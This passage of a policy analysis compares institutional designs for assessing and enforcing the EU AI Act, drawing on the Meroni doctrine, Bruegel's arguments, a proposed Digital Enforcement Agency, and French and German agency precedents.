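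The other group produced *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) in September. It focuses on guaranteed access to the most capable AI, mainly from foreign developers because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Its backers include the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). They want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. More computing power would help European evaluators run their own tests, and guaranteed access would make the EU less dependent on the goodwill of the companies it regulates, but the EU would still have to decide who should do the evaluating.

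### What the Meroni doctrine allows

EU law limits the powers that the Commission and the legislators can delegate to an agency. The rule comes from a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let outside bodies run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal, and Meroni challenged the payments they demanded. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

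The court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it rejected Britain's challenge to the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The judges upheld the power because the law set out when ESMA could use it and courts could review what it did. The legislators then went further with the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise 40 financial groups directly and can fine them.

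The Meroni doctrine concerns the power to decide, so it hardly affects an agency that only assesses. If such an agency tested a model and reported that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, nobody would be required to act on the report. The agency would need the power to demand access to the model, but legislators could define that power narrowly.

The doctrine matters much more for an agency that enforces. Bruegel distinguishes technical powers, such as inspecting companies, testing products and finding infringements, from discretionary ones, such as deciding which companies the strictest rules cover. It thinks fines can count as technical if the law sets clear criteria. Judging whether a company has done enough to reduce a systemic risk is harder to classify because it may be partly subjective. Overall, Bruegel sees less legal risk in delegating enforcement of the AI Act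 than of the Digital Markets Act, because the AI Act is mainly a product safety law.

This is convincing for duties such as keeping documents up to date, but less so for recalling a model. The Act's test for a recall, "necessary and appropriate", leaves much discretion. Before giving an agency that power, legislators would probably have to define how much risk justifies a recall, and so supply the public standard of acceptable risk that the Act now lacks. That standard would be useful even if they never created the agency, but it would be one of the hardest parts of the law to agree on.

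### One agency that assesses and enforces

Zenner and Koomen propose a Digital Enforcement Agency that would investigate AI providers and large platforms, evaluate their products and fine them. Its executive board would make the final decisions. The Commission would have a seat on the board but no vote, though it would still decide which models pose systemic risk.

Zenner and Koomen would build the agency from the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which now manages EU funding programmes. They chose HaDEA because it already has offices and staff in Brussels, and because few people are attached to its present form. But an executive agency cannot enforce rules against companies, so the plan needs a founding law for the new agency and amendments to the AI Act and the other digital laws.

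The staffing estimate is based on ten staff for each supervised company in each field, a ratio taken from AMLA. That gives 140 people for AI models and data processing, out of about 470 in total. About 350 of the 470 would come from the Commission's enforcement units, based on planned rather than current staffing. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because only half of AMLA's staff will supervise anyone directly, according to Bruegel, and the work of testing AI models depends more on the number of models and risks than on the number of companies.

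The plan would reduce the agency's dependence on the EU budget by charging companies fees. Large platforms already pay the Commission up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income, and Zenner and Koomen would add fees where a law has none, as with AI models. Under the same cap, a provider with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Some AI providers may lose money for years, so a fee based on revenue or computing power would be more reliable.

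The strongest argument for this design is that foreign threats would have less effect. Bruegel explains why with a simple game between the EU and the United States. The payoffs here are invented but follow Bruegel's assumptions. Enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the United States' by 2. A trade war lowers the EU's payoff by 5 and the United States' by a further 4.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
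|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU +3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces the law and the United States does nothing, because tariffs would only add to its losses. If the United States convincingly commits to retaliating, the EU gets −2 from enforcing and 0 from backing down, so it backs down. But if an independent agency will enforce the law whatever happens, the United States gets −6 from retaliating and −2 from doing nothing, so it has no reason to carry out its threat.

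The argument depends on the US government behaving as the game assumes. A president who likes tariffs for other reasons might impose them anyway, or might threaten the legislators who can change the agency's powers. Bruegel cites the US State Department's threat of retaliation in January 2026, after Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating the social network X. Bruegel regards the threat as empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations. An assessment agency like EFSA would leave the game unchanged, because the Commission would still decide whether to enforce.

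Research on independent regulators offers some support for the idea. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries that linked formal independence to a better reputation for enforcement. Other studies found that the benefit disappears when governments keep some control in practice. Bruegel calls the evidence limited, and countries that give regulators independence may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain the link.

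France has tried combining the two tasks in one agency. In July 2015, ANSES, which already assessed the risks of pesticides, took over the agriculture ministry's power to authorise pesticide products for sale. It keeps assessment and authorisation in separate directorates, an arrangement called functional separation. The EU still decides which active substances are allowed, and ANSES decides on the products that contain them.

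Ministers kept trying to influence the results. In early 2023 ANSES began withdrawing the main uses of S-metolachlor, a weedkiller that had contaminated groundwater. The agriculture minister publicly asked it to reconsider, and ANSES refused. The EU ended the substance's approval the following winter. In July 2025 the government issued a decree requiring ANSES to take account of the ministry's priorities when scheduling applications. ANSES resisted pressure over a single decision, but the government could still change the rules the agency works under.

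Germany divides the same work between two bodies, both created in 2002 after the BSE crisis. The BfR assesses the health risks of pesticides, and the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety (BVL) authorises the products. The agriculture minister oversees both. This division makes it easier to tell a scientific judgment from a regulatory one, because different bodies sign them. In France, where ANSES does both jobs, people who dislike an authorisation may suspect that the agency adjusted its assessment to fit the decision, or the reverse. The German division did not, however, prevent the BfR from copying passages of the manufacturers' application on glyphosate.

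Bruegel argues against moving enforcement of the AI Act to an independent agency for now. Its earlier paper, *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (September 2025), called in general terms for such an agency, arguing that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Bruegel's fuller analysis of March 2026 supports an agency only for the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. The rules on AI are still changing, and officials who enforce a law learn things that help them rewrite it. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied.

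Zenner and Koomen answer that their agency would begin work in the 2028–2034 budget period, when the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for at least two years. That helps with the legal text, but the technology will probably keep changing quickly. Their division of powers also fits AI awkwardly. The Commission would decide whether a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk, which is largely a technical question, while the agency would decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use, which is much more political. They concede that giving an agency such strong powers with so little Commission oversight creates a constitutional tension that only treaty reform could fully resolve.

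### How the five designs compare

| Design | Industry influence | Political influence | Speed | Expertise | Legal feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall in the AI Office | Depends on rules for staff and contractors | Weak protection, unless legislators guarantee it | Ready in weeks, with quick contact afterwards | Keeps the safety staff together | Internal decision |
| Stronger Scientific Panel | Depends on rules for members | Can expose pressure but not stop it | Ready in months, but slow at testing | Leading scientists, part-time | Mostly an implementing regulation |
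| Separate assessment agency | Depends on rules for staff and experts | Protects findings but not decisions | Years to create, with a handover in each case | Divides a small staff unless the EU hires many more | New law, with little difficulty under Meroni |
| Non-regulatory institutes | High risk if companies control access | Depends on the government in charge | UK institute already testing, EU capacity due in 2027 | Strong in Britain, still developing in the EU | No new EU law |
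| Agency that assesses and enforces | Depends on its rules, and companies have more to gain from influencing it | Best protection for findings and decisions | Years to create, with no handover afterwards | Largest single staff | New law and amendments, with limits under Meroni |

The arrangements differ least in the column on industry influence, because conflict-of-interest rules matter more there than legal form. For example, outside advisers to the agency Zenner and Koomen propose would have to list in a public register their past and present business with the companies it supervises, and wait before advising on a former client. The Commission could already impose the same conditions on the AI Office's contractors.

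The EU could combine several designs. A firewall, a stronger panel and the planned evaluation capacity would work well together, because the AI Office could run the urgent tests, the EU evaluators could repeat some of them, and the panel could publish a view on both sets of results. A separate assessment agency would replace the firewall and make the new evaluation capacity partly redundant. The Commission could therefore save money by designing that capacity so that an agency could later absorb it.

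### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2028 to judge whether the Office's powers and resources are sufficient. By August 2029, the Commission must also report on how enforcement is organised and whether an EU agency is needed to fix any shortcomings. It can attach a proposal to change the law to that report.

Neither review requires anyone to create an agency, and the Commission would be judging whether to give up some of its own powers. Bruegel notes that national governments have also been more reluctant than Parliament to set up independent enforcement agencies, although ministers from 13 countries discussed a single digital regulator in October 2025.

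If the Commission waited for the second review and proposed an agency in August 2029, and the process took as long as it did for AMLA, the agency would not be fully operational until around 2036. Zenner and Koomen therefore want the EU to prepare the agency during the current negotiations over the 2028–2034 budget, so that a complete plan is ready by the time of the reviews. They argue that governments will more readily accept a reorganised HaDEA as part of a new budget than a new body proposed on its own.

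The reviews will also need evidence, which the Commission can start producing now. If the safety unit signs and dates its findings before the compliance unit sees them, reviewers in 2028 can check how often the Commission's decisions departed from those findings, how long the Commission took to act and what reasons it gave. Without such a record, the reviewers will have to rely on leaks and the Commission's own account.
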